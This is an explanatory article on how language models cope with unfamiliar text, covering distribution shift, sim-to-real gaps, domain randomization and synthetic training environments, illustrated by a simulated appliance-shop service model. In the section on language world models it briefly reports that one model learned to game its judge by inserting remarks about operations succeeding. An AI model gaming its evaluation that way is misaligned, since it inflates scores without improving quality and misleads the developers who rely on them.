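# Out-of-distribution robustness of language models: simulated training, real-world text, and when to retrain

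## What counts as unfamiliar text for a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on examples, and it usually does best on text that resembles them. Out-of-distribution robustness is a model's ability to keep working well on text that does not. This matters in practice because developers train and test many models in artificial settings, with invented customers and mock software, and then release them to real people, whose writing may not resemble the training examples.

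### Training and deployment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of developing a model. During pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples from the internet. With text, the model usually has to predict the next fragment of a passage. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm makes small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that its next prediction is slightly more accurate. Pre-training takes weeks or months.

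Post-training then fits the model to particular work. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but a chat with an annoyed customer has no correct answer to check against, so somebody has to decide what a good reply looks like or leave the scoring to another model.

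Deployment is the period in which real users or systems use the model. The model is normally frozen during deployment, meaning its weights stay fixed. In *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for customers who build on Claude models, Anthropic promises never to update the weights behind an existing model name and to give each newer version a new name. The software around the model, such as safety filters and request-routing code, can still change, and Anthropic warns that this occasionally alters behaviour in small ways.

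### A customer-service model meets the public

Suppose an online shop for kitchen appliances wants a language model to answer its customers but has few real transcripts. Its engineers generate fifty thousand simulated conversations about late parcels, returns and disputed charges, with a second language model playing the customers. They train the service model on these conversations and then open it to the public.

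*Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications* (Dashore, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method used for a car-retail chatbot from the American bank Capital One. The simulated user, a language model playing the customer, received the conversation so far, a list of what the chatbot could do, a starting topic, an invented customer profile and the vehicles in stock. It kept talking until it reached its assigned goal.

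A model's input distribution is the range of inputs it receives and how often each kind occurs. An out-of-distribution input is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) expresses this as p_train ≠ p_test.

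A little more notation shows where such a difference can sit. Write X for a customer's message and Y for the correct reply. The probability of meeting a particular pair is then

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X),

that is, how often the message arrives, multiplied by how likely that reply is to be the correct one for it. Either factor can change once the shop's doors open.

Some real messages will be of a kind that nobody included in the simulation, such as a customer's report that a toaster caught fire. Coverage is the share of real inputs that the simulated distribution can produce at all, so if four real messages in a hundred are of this sort, coverage is 96%. A message can also be unfamiliar just because of the language it is written in. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of models that operate software for a user. When the instructions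 switched from English to Chinese, the error rate of GPT-5 rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in its fields in Chinese where the software accepted only English.

Other messages are familiar but arrive in new proportions. Suppose 90% of the simulated conversations concern delivery and 10% concern disputed charges, and the model handles 95% of the delivery cases correctly but only 60% of the disputes. Its overall score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. If disputes make up 40% of real conversations, the score falls to 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81%, even though the model and the types of message are the same. Simulated customers can easily cause this error because language models tend to play people who are too agreeable. *DIAL* (2025), a study of simulated conversation, found that simulators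 not trained on real dialogue raised far fewer issues than real users did, while those trained on it came close to the real rate.

Finally, the correct answer to the same question can change. If the shop shortens its returns period from sixty days to thirty, the answer to "Can I return the kettle I bought six weeks ago?" changes from yes to no. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives a similar example from language, in which a negative word becomes slang for something good. The shop can handle its policy change by pasting the current returns policy into every conversation. The input then changes along with the answer, and the model only has to read the policy correctly. This works only for rules that someone has written down and remembered to supply.

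The textbook terms divide these changes slightly differently. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how models age, defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same, and concept drift as a change in P(Y | X). Label shift is a change in P(Y), the mix of correct answers, as when a larger share of cases ends in a refund. Covariate shift covers both new kinds of message and new proportions, since both alter P(X). The two are worth distinguishing when building a simulator, because engineers can correct wrong proportions by giving more weight to the dispute conversations they already have, but they can't use reweighting to add a conversation about a fire to a set that has none. In practice, the changes tend to happen together. When the shop shortens its returns period, more customers write in to complain, and a few of them cite a consumer law that no simulated customer ever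 mentioned.

### Why the usual test misses all of this

The usual check on a trained model is a held-out test. The engineers set aside a random tenth of the invented conversations, train the model on the rest, and score it on that tenth. This can detect a model that has only memorised its examples, but not distribution shift, because a random split gives both parts the same distribution. If none of the invented conversations involves a fire, none of the test conversations will either. Disputes make up 10% of the test because they make up 10% of the invented conversations, and the return period in the answer key is still sixty days.

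Dashore and colleagues tested their chatbot's model on 1,424 held-out simulated conversations. They wanted a small, fast model to match a much larger one at the same job, so this was a sensible test, and the small model did better on several parts of the job. The score is much less informative about how the model would handle customers the simulator would never have produced.

### Familiarity comes in degrees

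The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an out-of-distribution failure as one that occurs on inputs, environments or tasks "not encountered during training". Read strictly, this definition covers nearly every message, since few customers repeat a training example word for word. How much an input differs from the training examples, and in what way, matters more than whether it counts as out-of-distribution.

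The forum essay *Broadening the training set for alignment*, by a former researcher on neural-network models of the brain, compares the training examples to an island and unfamiliar inputs to the water in and around it. Its example task is recognising forks. A known fork under slightly different lighting is on dry land, and a new fork of similar design is near the shore. If the training forks had either three tines or five, a four-tined fork is in a lake, because familiar examples surround it but none share its number of tines. A six-tined fork is in a bay, because it goes beyond all the examples only in its number of tines. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table against the light, is far out to sea. For the shop, if the invented orders contained either one item or five, an order for three is in a lake, and a school's order for ninety kettles is in a bay.

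Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measured how far text was from a model's training data in a setting they fully controlled. They trained a small model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, so any typo was new to it. They then misspelt a growing share of the words and used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, to count how many features were active. The count rose almost in a straight line, reaching nearly 30% above normal when every word contained a typo, and they found no threshold at which the text stopped being familiar.

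Performance fell less evenly. The same researchers added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and tested three small models from 2024 and 2025. With one word in twenty misspelt, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. Misspelling three words in four lowered GPT-4o mini's score by only another six points, less than the 7.2 points it had already lost. The internet is full of misspellings, so all three models must have seen them in training, yet even a small share of typos lowered their scores.

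Text can also differ from a model's training data in more than one way. In the figures that Liu and colleagues cite, all five models made fewer errors with instructions in Igbo than in Chinese, though Igbo makes up only a tiny fraction of online text, so rarity in training is a poor guide to difficulty by itself. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that does well on one unfamiliar test set also does well on others. They tracked two families of models, OLMo2 and OPT, across several such sets, controlled for performance on familiar data, and found no general pattern. Scores on two test sets could rise together for one model and move in opposite directions for another. A single "robustness score" therefore warrants caution, since it may reflect the chosen test set more than the model.

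### Where the boundary went

Unfamiliar text was easier to identify when researchers could name the dataset that had taught a model its task. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, or standard test, called BOSS, which covers five tasks and 20 datasets, with one familiar and three unfamiliar datasets for each task. Earlier tests had often used text that was labelled unfamiliar but differed little from the training data. For example, a model trained to judge the tone of Amazon product reviews scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews and 92.7% on film reviews, but 49.9% on tweets. Even when researchers knew the training dataset, they had no standard definition of an out-of-distribution example, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) observed.

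Training on much of the internet has made the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text even harder to find. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), a paper on detecting off-topic inputs, calls it "blurry". In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched for training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, and found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, two sets of programming exercises. The CodeForces figure is a lower bound, because the search covered all the post-training data but only a 1% sample of the pre-training data. Developers filter test questions out of their training data, but the filters mostly look for matching text, and the best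 single filter removed 6.5% of these reworded copies.

The copies affect scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of some items from a test, accuracy on the test's other items rose by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on related tests mostly stayed the same. A high score on a "new" test can therefore reflect earlier training on similar questions. The shop's engineers cannot be sure that any test they devise is unfamiliar to the model. But the internet holds plenty of complaints about burning toasters, so pre-training may have supplied what the invented conversations left out. For most commercial models, nobody outside the developer can check what the training data contained.

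### The sim-to-real gap

Even if nobody can draw the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text, a developer can compare a model's results before and after release. A simulated environment is an artificial setting (code, a database or another model) that responds to a model's actions in place of the real world. The shop's simulated environment consists of pretend customers and a mock order system. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example at Nubank, a bank with a large customer-service operation in Brazil. Synthetic customers respond to each reply from the bank's service model, and the simulator generates fake data, such as a delivery record, when the model requests it. No real customers are exposed to the model's mistakes. Alcobaça and colleagues prefer this to hand-written test cases, which cover only the situations somebody thought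 to include.

The sim-to-real gap is the model's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in real use. Liu and colleagues, who take the idea from robotics, write it as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π),

where π is the model's way of acting, ψ_s its score in simulation and ψ_r its score in reality. The shop's model scored 91.5% with invented customers and 81% with real ones, so its gap is 10.5 percentage points. A gap of zero is no certificate of quality, because a model that fails half its customers in both settings has one. And the second score exists only after real people have used the model, so before release the developer has to estimate the gap or hope that it is small.

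Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four ways a simulation can differ from reality: what the model observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds, and what counts as success. For instance, a mock order system that always responds immediately gives the model no practice handling timeouts.

### Two disputes

One dispute is over how well simulated training can prepare a language model before release. Proponents argue that because the simulator only has to produce text, a developer can easily generate customers of every temper, language and complaint, until real customers look like more variations on the simulated ones. Sceptics reply that a simulator contains only what its builders put in or what its underlying model tends to produce, and that serious failures come disproportionately from messages nobody foresaw. Both sides generally accept that variety helps, but they disagree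 about whether coverage can come close enough to complete, and whether training on enough variety lets a model handle the cases the simulator missed.

The other dispute is about how to update a model after release, as the world changes from what the model learned. The shop can keep its model frozen and retrain it at intervals, which means producing new weights from newer data, testing them and releasing them as a new version. Or it can use continual learning, which changes the weights repeatedly as conversations come in. A frozen model keeps behaving as it did when tested, but its answers go out of date. A model that keeps learning can pick up the new returns policy within days, but each update may damage something that used to work, and the shop ran last month's tests on different weights.

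*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), which proposes a procedure for maintaining deployed models, starts from two difficulties. Correct answers often arrive late, and corrupted data can look the same as a real change in the correct answers to a monitor that counts errors. If the order system starts sending faulty records, the shop's model will suddenly appear to be wrong about returns, just as it would after a change of policy. Learning quickly would help customers if the policy had changed, but it would spoil a correct model if the records were faulty.

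## The case for training and testing in simulation

The case for simulation starts from how a language model deals with the world. Its supporters rely on three premises:

- A model that works in text takes in only symbols and puts out only symbols.
- Software can generate symbols in any quantity, copy them, and replay them exactly.
- Varied practice teaches general skill, whereas narrow practice teaches the quirks of a few exercises.

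They conclude that a developer can vary the practice so widely that real use becomes, for the model, one more variation.

The appliance shop's model works entirely in text, so a simulation only has to reproduce the text. The model receives an order record containing "delayed at depot" and writes an apology, or a command that issues a refund. If a mock order system returns the same characters as the real one, the model has no way to tell them apart. Developers can also replay real conversations, but a recording fits only until the model writes something that the original employee did not. After that, they need another way to produce the customer's next message.

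### What a robot's simulator has to imitate

Robot builders have a harder job than builders of software agents, which are models that carry out a task in steps by using software tools. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper by the group Grid Robotics, compares the two and lists four conditions that help agents in software work: the agent reads and writes the environment's own language, programs can check the results, decades of public examples exist, and engineers can easily copy, reset and replay the environment.

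All four are weaker for physical robots. A camera doesn't show how heavy an object is or how hard a gripper is pressing on it. Simulators reproduce the motion of rigid bodies well but not every kind of contact, and real joints wear out. Collecting real experience is also slow. The robot dataset DROID holds about 350 hours of interaction, which took 50 people twelve months to gather. If a robot drops a glass and breaks it, the glass can't be restored from a backup.

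Copies of a simulation are of little use if a model learns the same thing from each, so the case for simulation also depends on the premise about varied practice. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, defend that premise by separating three ways to give a model more practice. The shop could record more attempts at the same refund, invent new requests within the same order system, or build other order systems with different tools, different error messages and a rule that managers must approve refunds. Zhang and colleagues argue that the first two mainly build competence under one set of rules, and that a model learns to adapt to unfamiliar rules by practising under many.

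They also propose a test of whether two environments, E and E′, really differ:

d(E, E′) = sup_π D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′)).

Here z is the record of everything the agent observes, does and receives as feedback, and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. sup_π takes the largest difference that any permitted way of acting, π, can reveal. If the result is zero, the agent can't distinguish the environments, however different their code, and the second one adds nothing. Counting environments or tasks can therefore overstate their variety. *BehaviorPilot* (2026) similarly notes that many tasks that look different still exercise the same patterns of tool use.

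### Making reality one more variation

Tuning a robot simulator to match the physical machine is slow and error-prone. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) instead used a crude simulator and varied its scenes widely. They trained a neural network on the simulated pictures to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. From one picture to the next, they changed the objects' positions and textures, the surfaces of the table and floor, the lights, the camera's placement and angle, and the number of irrelevant objects. The textures were random colours, gradients and checks, so the scenes looked nothing like a real room.

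The network located simple geometric blocks in real webcam photographs with an average error of about 1.5 cm, even though it had never trained on a real image of the task. Its error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 cm.

This is domain randomization, which means varying a simulator's details widely so that reality looks like one more variation. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to Jakobi's 1997 proposal to completely randomize the parts of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomize the parts that do. In *Sim to real transfer of robotic control with dynamics randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the simulated physics instead of the pictures, and their robot arm pushed an object about as well in reality as in simulation.

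To see why this can work, write ξ for the simulator's settings and p(ξ) for the distribution from which the developer draws them. Training looks for the way of acting π with the highest average score,

E_{ξ∼p(ξ)}[ψ(π, ξ)],

where ψ(π, ξ) is the score under one choice of settings. A network that recognised blocks by their colour would fail under most settings, so training pushes it towards size and shape, which stay the same. Reality corresponds to some setting that nobody knows exactly, and a wide p(ξ) makes it more likely to fall inside the range. But a high average does not guarantee a high score at that particular setting, and a simulator can only vary what it has a setting for. Tobin and colleagues kept the table at a fixed height, so nothing in the training prepared their network for a taller one.

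*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that use software tools. Noisy text replaces sensor noise, failed requests replace faulty motors, and irrelevant tools replace clutter on the table. The paper defines 22 kinds of disturbance and links each to a documented failure or published study. In one documented failure, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent software froze.

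For the shop, this means varying much more than the customers' spelling:

- **Wording:** the same complaint arrives as a curt fragment, a long story or a message full of typos.
- **Tools:** the refund tool changes its name, or sits beside another that looks similar but does something else.
- **Errors:** the order system times out, rejects a password or returns half a record.
- **Data:** one customer has no orders, another has ninety, and two share a name.
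- **User character:** some customers are patient, and others withhold the order number or change their minds.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) focuses on users, generating realistic personas for testing agents. When Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, altered wording lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points, while tool failures lowered it by about 30 points and misleading information about tools by about 40. A simulator that varies only the phrasing of requests would omit the tool problems that lowered accuracy most.

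### Building an environment from code

Somebody still has to build all these environments, and writing them by hand is slow. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model, GPT-5, do it. Their system, Agent World Model, produces ordinary software with a database behind it, in roughly the order a software team would follow:

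1. **Scenario.** Starting from 100 names of popular websites, the model describes further sites and apps. Filters keep those that store and change records, remove near-duplicates and limit common categories.
2. **Tasks.** The model writes ten things a user might want done in each scenario. These serve as the requirements for everything that follows.
3. **Database.** The model designs the tables that the tasks need and fills them with sample records, so that every task is possible from the start.
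4. **Tools.** It specifies the operations an agent may call, then writes the Python code behind them. Each call reads or changes the database.
5. **Checker.** It writes code that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. A language model acting as judge reads this comparison along with the record of the attempt and decides whether the agent completed the task, partly completed it or failed, or whether the environment itself broke.

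The system runs the generated code as it goes, and if something crashes, it returns the error message to the model so it can try again, up to five times. An appliance shop built this way might have tables for customers, orders and refunds. If the task were to refund a broken kettle, the checker could look for one new refund for the right order and amount, regardless of how the agent issued it.

Wang and colleagues produced 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. The average environment has about 2,000 lines of code. Generation cost about $57 per 100 environments, and designing the tools was the most expensive step. *EnvSched* (2026) lists two smaller collections, one with 85 environments and another with 191. The number of environments seems to matter, since Wang and colleagues found that training in ten made a small model worse while training in 526 made it better.

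The environments are cheap, but their software is often faulty. When two language models reviewed 100 of them, one found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%, and they judged that bugs blocked 14% and 11.5% of tasks respectively. Many of the bugs involved unusual inputs, and only about 4% of attempts during training ran into an environment error. The environments also leave out logins, conversation with a user and requests that the agent should refuse, all of which a real shop has.

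The difficulty of simulated tasks also matters. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), which builds practice environments for agents that type commands into a computer, estimates how often the current model solves a task, then adjusts the task accordingly. Its methods used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens (fragments of text) to produce 100 working environments.

### Building an environment from predictions

The other approach replaces the software with a language world model, which is a language model trained to predict what an environment would return after an action. If an agent types a command to list the files in a folder, the world model writes a plausible list without running the command.

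*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes two such models. They imitate seven kinds of environment: software tools, web search, command-line terminals, programming projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. For the phones, websites and desktops, they work with a written description of the screen instead of an image. The prediction has the form

ô_{t+1} = f_θ(c, o_{≤t}, a_{≤t}),

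where c is an opening description of the environment, o_{≤t} is everything the environment has returned so far, a_{≤t} is every action up to and including the latest, and θ stands for the model's weights. The opening description can include the starting state, such as which programs the computer has and how much disk space is free.

In the first of three training stages, continual pre-training, the model learns to predict the responses in a large body of recorded interactions. It also trains on texts about subjects such as law, medicine and finance, because it needs some medical knowledge, for example, to simulate a hospital system believably. Many recorded responses merely repeat the request, so the Qwen Team excludes most of that text from the learning signal.

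In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on 7,094 examples that contain explicit reasoning about what the action will do, followed by the predicted response. Another model wrote three versions of each example, and a judge picked the best one or discarded the example if all three were poor.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. A judge model scores each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality, and for some examples a program also checks whether the prediction is correct. During this stage the model learned to raise its score from the judge by inserting remarks about how successfully the operation had gone, which is one reason the Qwen Team kept the program's checks in the score.

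On the Qwen Team's own test, which compares predictions with real responses, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the same base model without this training. The larger model scored 68.5 on programming projects but only 37.8 on web search, where predictions require knowledge of what is on the web. All three candidate judge models the team compared rated factual accuracy the weakest of the five qualities and format and consistency the strongest, so a prediction can be well formatted and consistent but factually wrong.

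### Which kind of simulator to use

Code keeps a simulation more consistent than a language world model does. Once the mock shop's database records a refund, every later query finds it. A language world model has to infer the refund from the preceding text, and twenty steps later it may return a record in which the refund never happened. *False Prophets* (2026), a study of the security of world models, likewise rates them as less reliable than virtual machines (real software running on a simulated computer) but more flexible.

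*ToolSpace* (2026) describes simulation by language model as cheap to scale, while Wang and colleagues call it expensive, mostly because they are referring to different costs. A new environment for a language world model needs little more than a description, but every step the agent takes requires another run of the model. Wang and colleagues train with 1,024 copies of their environments at once and allow up to 20 steps in each, so a single round could require 20,480 model calls to simulate the responses. An environment written in code costs more to build but very little to run at each step.

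A language world model can simulate a wider range of environments than code can. Code suits services that consist of records and rules, whereas a world model can imitate a search engine, or a company's private software that no outsider can copy. The Qwen Team says it wants environments that are hard to obtain otherwise and the ability to change their behaviour with a written instruction, rather than to save money. That control turned out to be important, because training against the simulator without detailed instructions brought little or no benefit on tool-use tasks.

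A developer can also combine the two, using a database to keep the facts consistent and a model to write the text. The Qwen Team did this for practice at web search. It built 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, and had the world model write search results that agreed with those facts.

### Why not practise on the real service?

An order system that moves real money is a poor place to train a model, even if the system works perfectly. Reinforcement learning involves thousands of attempts, many of them bad, and the shop can't let a half-trained model send thousands of mistaken refunds. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, safety and privacy among the obstacles to learning from real systems, and adds that real conditions are impossible to reproduce. Many services also have no public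 interface that an agent could use to practise.

Simulation can produce rare events on demand. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, the instruction to the world model is to simulate a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space. A large software package must download normally and then fail while unpacking, and later commands must show the disk as full. An agent might run for a long time before meeting that sequence by chance. The shop could likewise rehearse the burning toaster a thousand times, with a different customer each time, without putting anyone in danger.

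The same control helps with testing. If the shop tests two versions of its model with the same starting records and the same sequence of failures, it can more confidently attribute a difference in their scores to the models than if each had served different customers.

Invented worlds also help teach models to search. One such world is set in 2030, after 430 people have moved to Mars. A model can't answer questions about them from memory, so it has to search, and it won't mistake an invented search result for a fact about the real world.

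### A simple interface to a complicated world

The obvious objection is that a simulator has to model more than the text. What happens after the message "Refund issued" depends on a bank, a payment company and a customer who may already have complained to both. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of text simulators, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, that text worlds also have their own difficulties. Their vocabulary is open-ended, their descriptions are often ambiguous, and predicting what follows can take a great deal of background knowledge. Often there is no single correct next message. Grid Robotics, which draws a sharp contrast with robots, also concedes that agents on websites and desktop computers meet environments that change, hide information and can't be rolled back.

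Supporters of simulation have a good answer to part of this objection. The simulator has to produce responses that a bank could send, with sensible consequences, and in enough variety that the model learns to read them instead of assuming what they say. It doesn't have to predict what a particular bank will do on a particular day. The tables in Tobin and colleagues' simulator didn't look like real tables, and a scenario with people living on Mars is also unrealistic. Inaccurate details are harmless, and even useful, when the model should learn not to depend on them.

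The case for simulation is weaker when the simulator gets the consequences of an action wrong. Suppose that in every mock shop a refund is final as soon as the tool returns "OK", while real banks sometimes reject one two days later. Phrasing the request in ten thousand ways will not teach the model to check whether the money arrived. A developer who knows about late rejections can add them to the simulator in an afternoon. Otherwise, the developer is relying on the model having learned to check from practice with other delayed failures.

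## The case that simulation always leaves part of reality out

Sceptics accept that a developer can simulate late-rejected refunds after hearing of them, but say there will always be something else the developer hasn't heard of. They give several separate reasons, some much easier to answer than others.

Simulated and real inputs overlap, but each set includes things the other lacks. Real messages that the simulator can't produce leave the model unprepared. The model can also learn habits that work only in simulation from messages no real customer would send. For example, if simulated customers always give their order number the first time they're asked, the model can learn never to ask twice.

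### Four places where the mock shop differs from the real one

Liu and colleagues list four differences between simulation and reality. These match the parts of a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts in steps. The parts are observation, action, transition (what happens next) and reward (what counts as success). The last column below shows how much accuracy models lost on average when Zhou and colleagues disturbed each part separately.

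| Part | Mock shop | Real shop | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Customers write tidy sentences | Customers make typos and phrase things oddly | Under 5 points |
| Action | There is one refund tool | Two tools share the name "refund" | 10 to 20 points |
| Transition | The order system always responds | The order system times out | About 30 points |
| Reward | Any correct refund counts as success | Cost and speed also matter | About 40 points |

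In the reward tests, models often picked a tool because its name suggested efficiency, even though its description listed a higher cost. That could equally count as an observation problem, since the model reads the name. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) classified the disturbances differently and found that the most damaging ones affected what a tool returns. Zhou and colleagues count a garbled reply from a tool as a transition problem. The ranking of the four gaps therefore depends partly on how researchers define them, so the table isn't a list of priorities for developers.

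Larger models did not reliably do better. In one family that Zhou and colleagues tested, the version with 32 billion weights lost 39.6 points when tools failed, while the version with 8 billion lost 29.6. Both are small by current standards, so the result doesn't show how the largest models would do.

### A correct request in the wrong language

Zhou and colleagues changed only the spelling and phrasing of the input, which seems to have done little harm, as the observation row shows. Changing the language does much more damage. In *Lost in Execution*, by Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese. The researchers took English requests from a standard test of tool use, had GPT-5 translate them into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, and asked speakers of those languages to check the translations. The tools and their descriptions stayed in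 English.

The models' main error was filling in the tools' fields in Chinese. To confirm this, Luo and colleagues translated the requests again but left in English the words that belonged in those fields. Several models, including GPT-5, then made fewer errors, and in some cases they did as well as or better than with all-English requests. The models could evidently understand Chinese requests but had trouble with the convention that the fields be filled in in English.

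Luo and colleagues also tried three quick fixes: instructing the model to fill in the fields in English, translating the request beforehand, and translating the field values afterwards. All three helped with Chinese and Hindi, but none restored English-level performance. Translation slightly changed the wording, and the test counted only exact matches as correct. This probably exaggerates the drop in performance, since a real furniture shop might accept "large bed" for "queen-size bed". With Igbo, the fixes helped little and sometimes made results worse, because the models more often misinterpreted the request itself.

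Newer models still make this mistake. *BabelArena* (2026) sorted 1,600 failed attempts by five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that language errors made up a larger share of the failures in Tamil than in English, Chinese or Thai. Most of those errors involved the language used with tools.

Defenders of simulation can fairly say this gap is easy to close, because a developer who knows about it can translate the simulated requests and train on them. But the developer also has to know which language the tool expects. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) counts a field's language as correct when it matches the user's, whereas Luo and colleagues required English. Real tools may follow either convention. A model trained on only one could learn the wrong habit for the other, so the simulator needs to include both and give some indication of which applies.

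### Causes that nobody wrote down

The language a customer writes in is visible in the message, but other relevant facts may not be. Suppose two customers each write "My kettle has stopped working", but one bought it from the shop and the other from a reseller with a similar name. The correct replies differ. If every simulated customer bought directly from the shop, studying the wording of the messages will not reveal that the simulation left out reseller purchases.

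Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish two kinds of hidden variable. Some lie outside the text, such as facts about the writer. Others are visible to a human reader but are lost when the model converts the words into numbers. Either kind can undermine the usual way of predicting performance on new data, which gives more weight to the test examples that most resemble the new texts, because the weights can only correct for differences that the model's representation captures.

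Lin and colleagues put a limit on the resulting mistake. If L is the true average error on the new data and L̂ is the reweighted estimate, then

L ≤ L̂ + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The developer can estimate two of these quantities from data:

- σ measures how far the model's errors stray from what the visible features predict.
- ν measures how uneven the weights are. It grows as the old and new texts resemble each other less.

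The other three describe the hidden variables, so the developer has to assume values for them:

- C_Y measures how much of the unexplained error the hidden variables would account for.
- C_D measures how much the weights would change if the developer could see those variables.
- ρ measures how closely the two effects go together. If resellers' customers became more common but were no harder to serve, ρ would be zero and the estimate would need no correction.

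Suppose the shop's estimated failure rate is 4%, with σ = 0.2 and ν = 1.5. If the three hidden quantities multiply to 0.1, the correction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.03, and the true rate could be as high as 7%. If they multiply to 0.3, it could be as high as 13%. The developer can't determine from the formula which assumption is right. One way to choose a plausible value is to hide some known features and measure how much worse the estimate gets.

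Lin and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4.1 with a well-known set of competition maths problems and two altered versions. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning the problems required. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both, and further off when the reasoning had changed. They then compared several models as tools for making the estimate. GPT-4.1, the strongest of them, was the least affected by hidden variables on the harder version, largely because it detected that the problems were different, while the weaker models barely distinguished the two sets.

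This gives supporters of simulation a partial answer, because a better model loses less of what is in the text. It still can't recover facts that the text never contained. To prepare the model for those cases, the simulator can give two customers the same opening message but different purchase histories, so that the model learns to look up the order or ask where the kettle came from. This works well when the missing fact is available on request and somebody has thought to vary it.

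Assuming the worst about hidden causes can also hurt performance. When Lin and colleagues trained models to perform well under their bound, a moderate allowance for hidden variables improved results on real data from two tasks, rating the emotion of sentences and detecting hate speech, but a larger allowance made results worse. The bound also assumes that any text that can occur in the new setting could have occurred in the old one, so it doesn't apply to the burning toaster.

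### What the simulator's makers know

A person or a model has to invent every detail of a simulated shop, down to the toaster. In their survey of agent environments, Li and colleagues list limited coverage of scenarios among the weaknesses of hand-built simulators. They also point out that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure its diversity or its fidelity to the real world. A developer can therefore confirm that the mock refund tool subtracts the right amount and still have little idea what the mock shop omits.

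Even careful attempts at realism start from known problems. Zhou and colleagues drew their disturbances from recorded failures and existing studies, which sensibly avoided inventing irrelevant difficulties but limited the list to problems somebody had already encountered.

Using a language model to write the scenarios widens their range, because its training text describes far more mishaps than any team of engineers has experienced. The scenarios may well include a fire, a bereaved customer or a parcel delivered to a prison. Random combinations of ordinary details can also produce cases that nobody planned. But the model's scenarios come from what people have written down, and generating ten thousand of them doesn't add facts missing from its training text.

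Training on known problems may still help a model handle unknown ones. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but deliberately left out tool failures. They then made its first tool call fail and gave it a chance to recover. Its accuracy fell by 23.1 points, about 27% less than the 31.5-point drop for a similar model trained on clean examples. The researchers attribute the improvement to persistence, since the share of failed attempts in which the model gave up on calling a tool fell from 47% to 34%.

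This is the most encouraging evidence here for simulation, because the model improved on a problem it had never practised. But nearly three-quarters of the gap remained, and "try again" is a lesson that applies to more problems than most lessons do, though it wouldn't help the shop's model work out what to say about a fire.

### People and services that react

The customers in a simulator don't talk to one another. Real customers might discover that the word "fire" gets an instant refund and post the trick on a discount forum. Within a week, messages about burning toasters could go from one in ten thousand to one in fifty, though hardly any toasters were damaged. The simulated proportions would then be wrong, even if they had been accurate on the day of release.

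The distribution of inputs, P(X), is no longer fixed, because it depends on the model's way of acting, π. Changing the model to stop the trick changes the customers' behaviour again. Services can also react to the model. If a payment company slows down and ten thousand copies of a model all retry at once, they may turn a short delay into an outage, which testing one copy at a time would never show.

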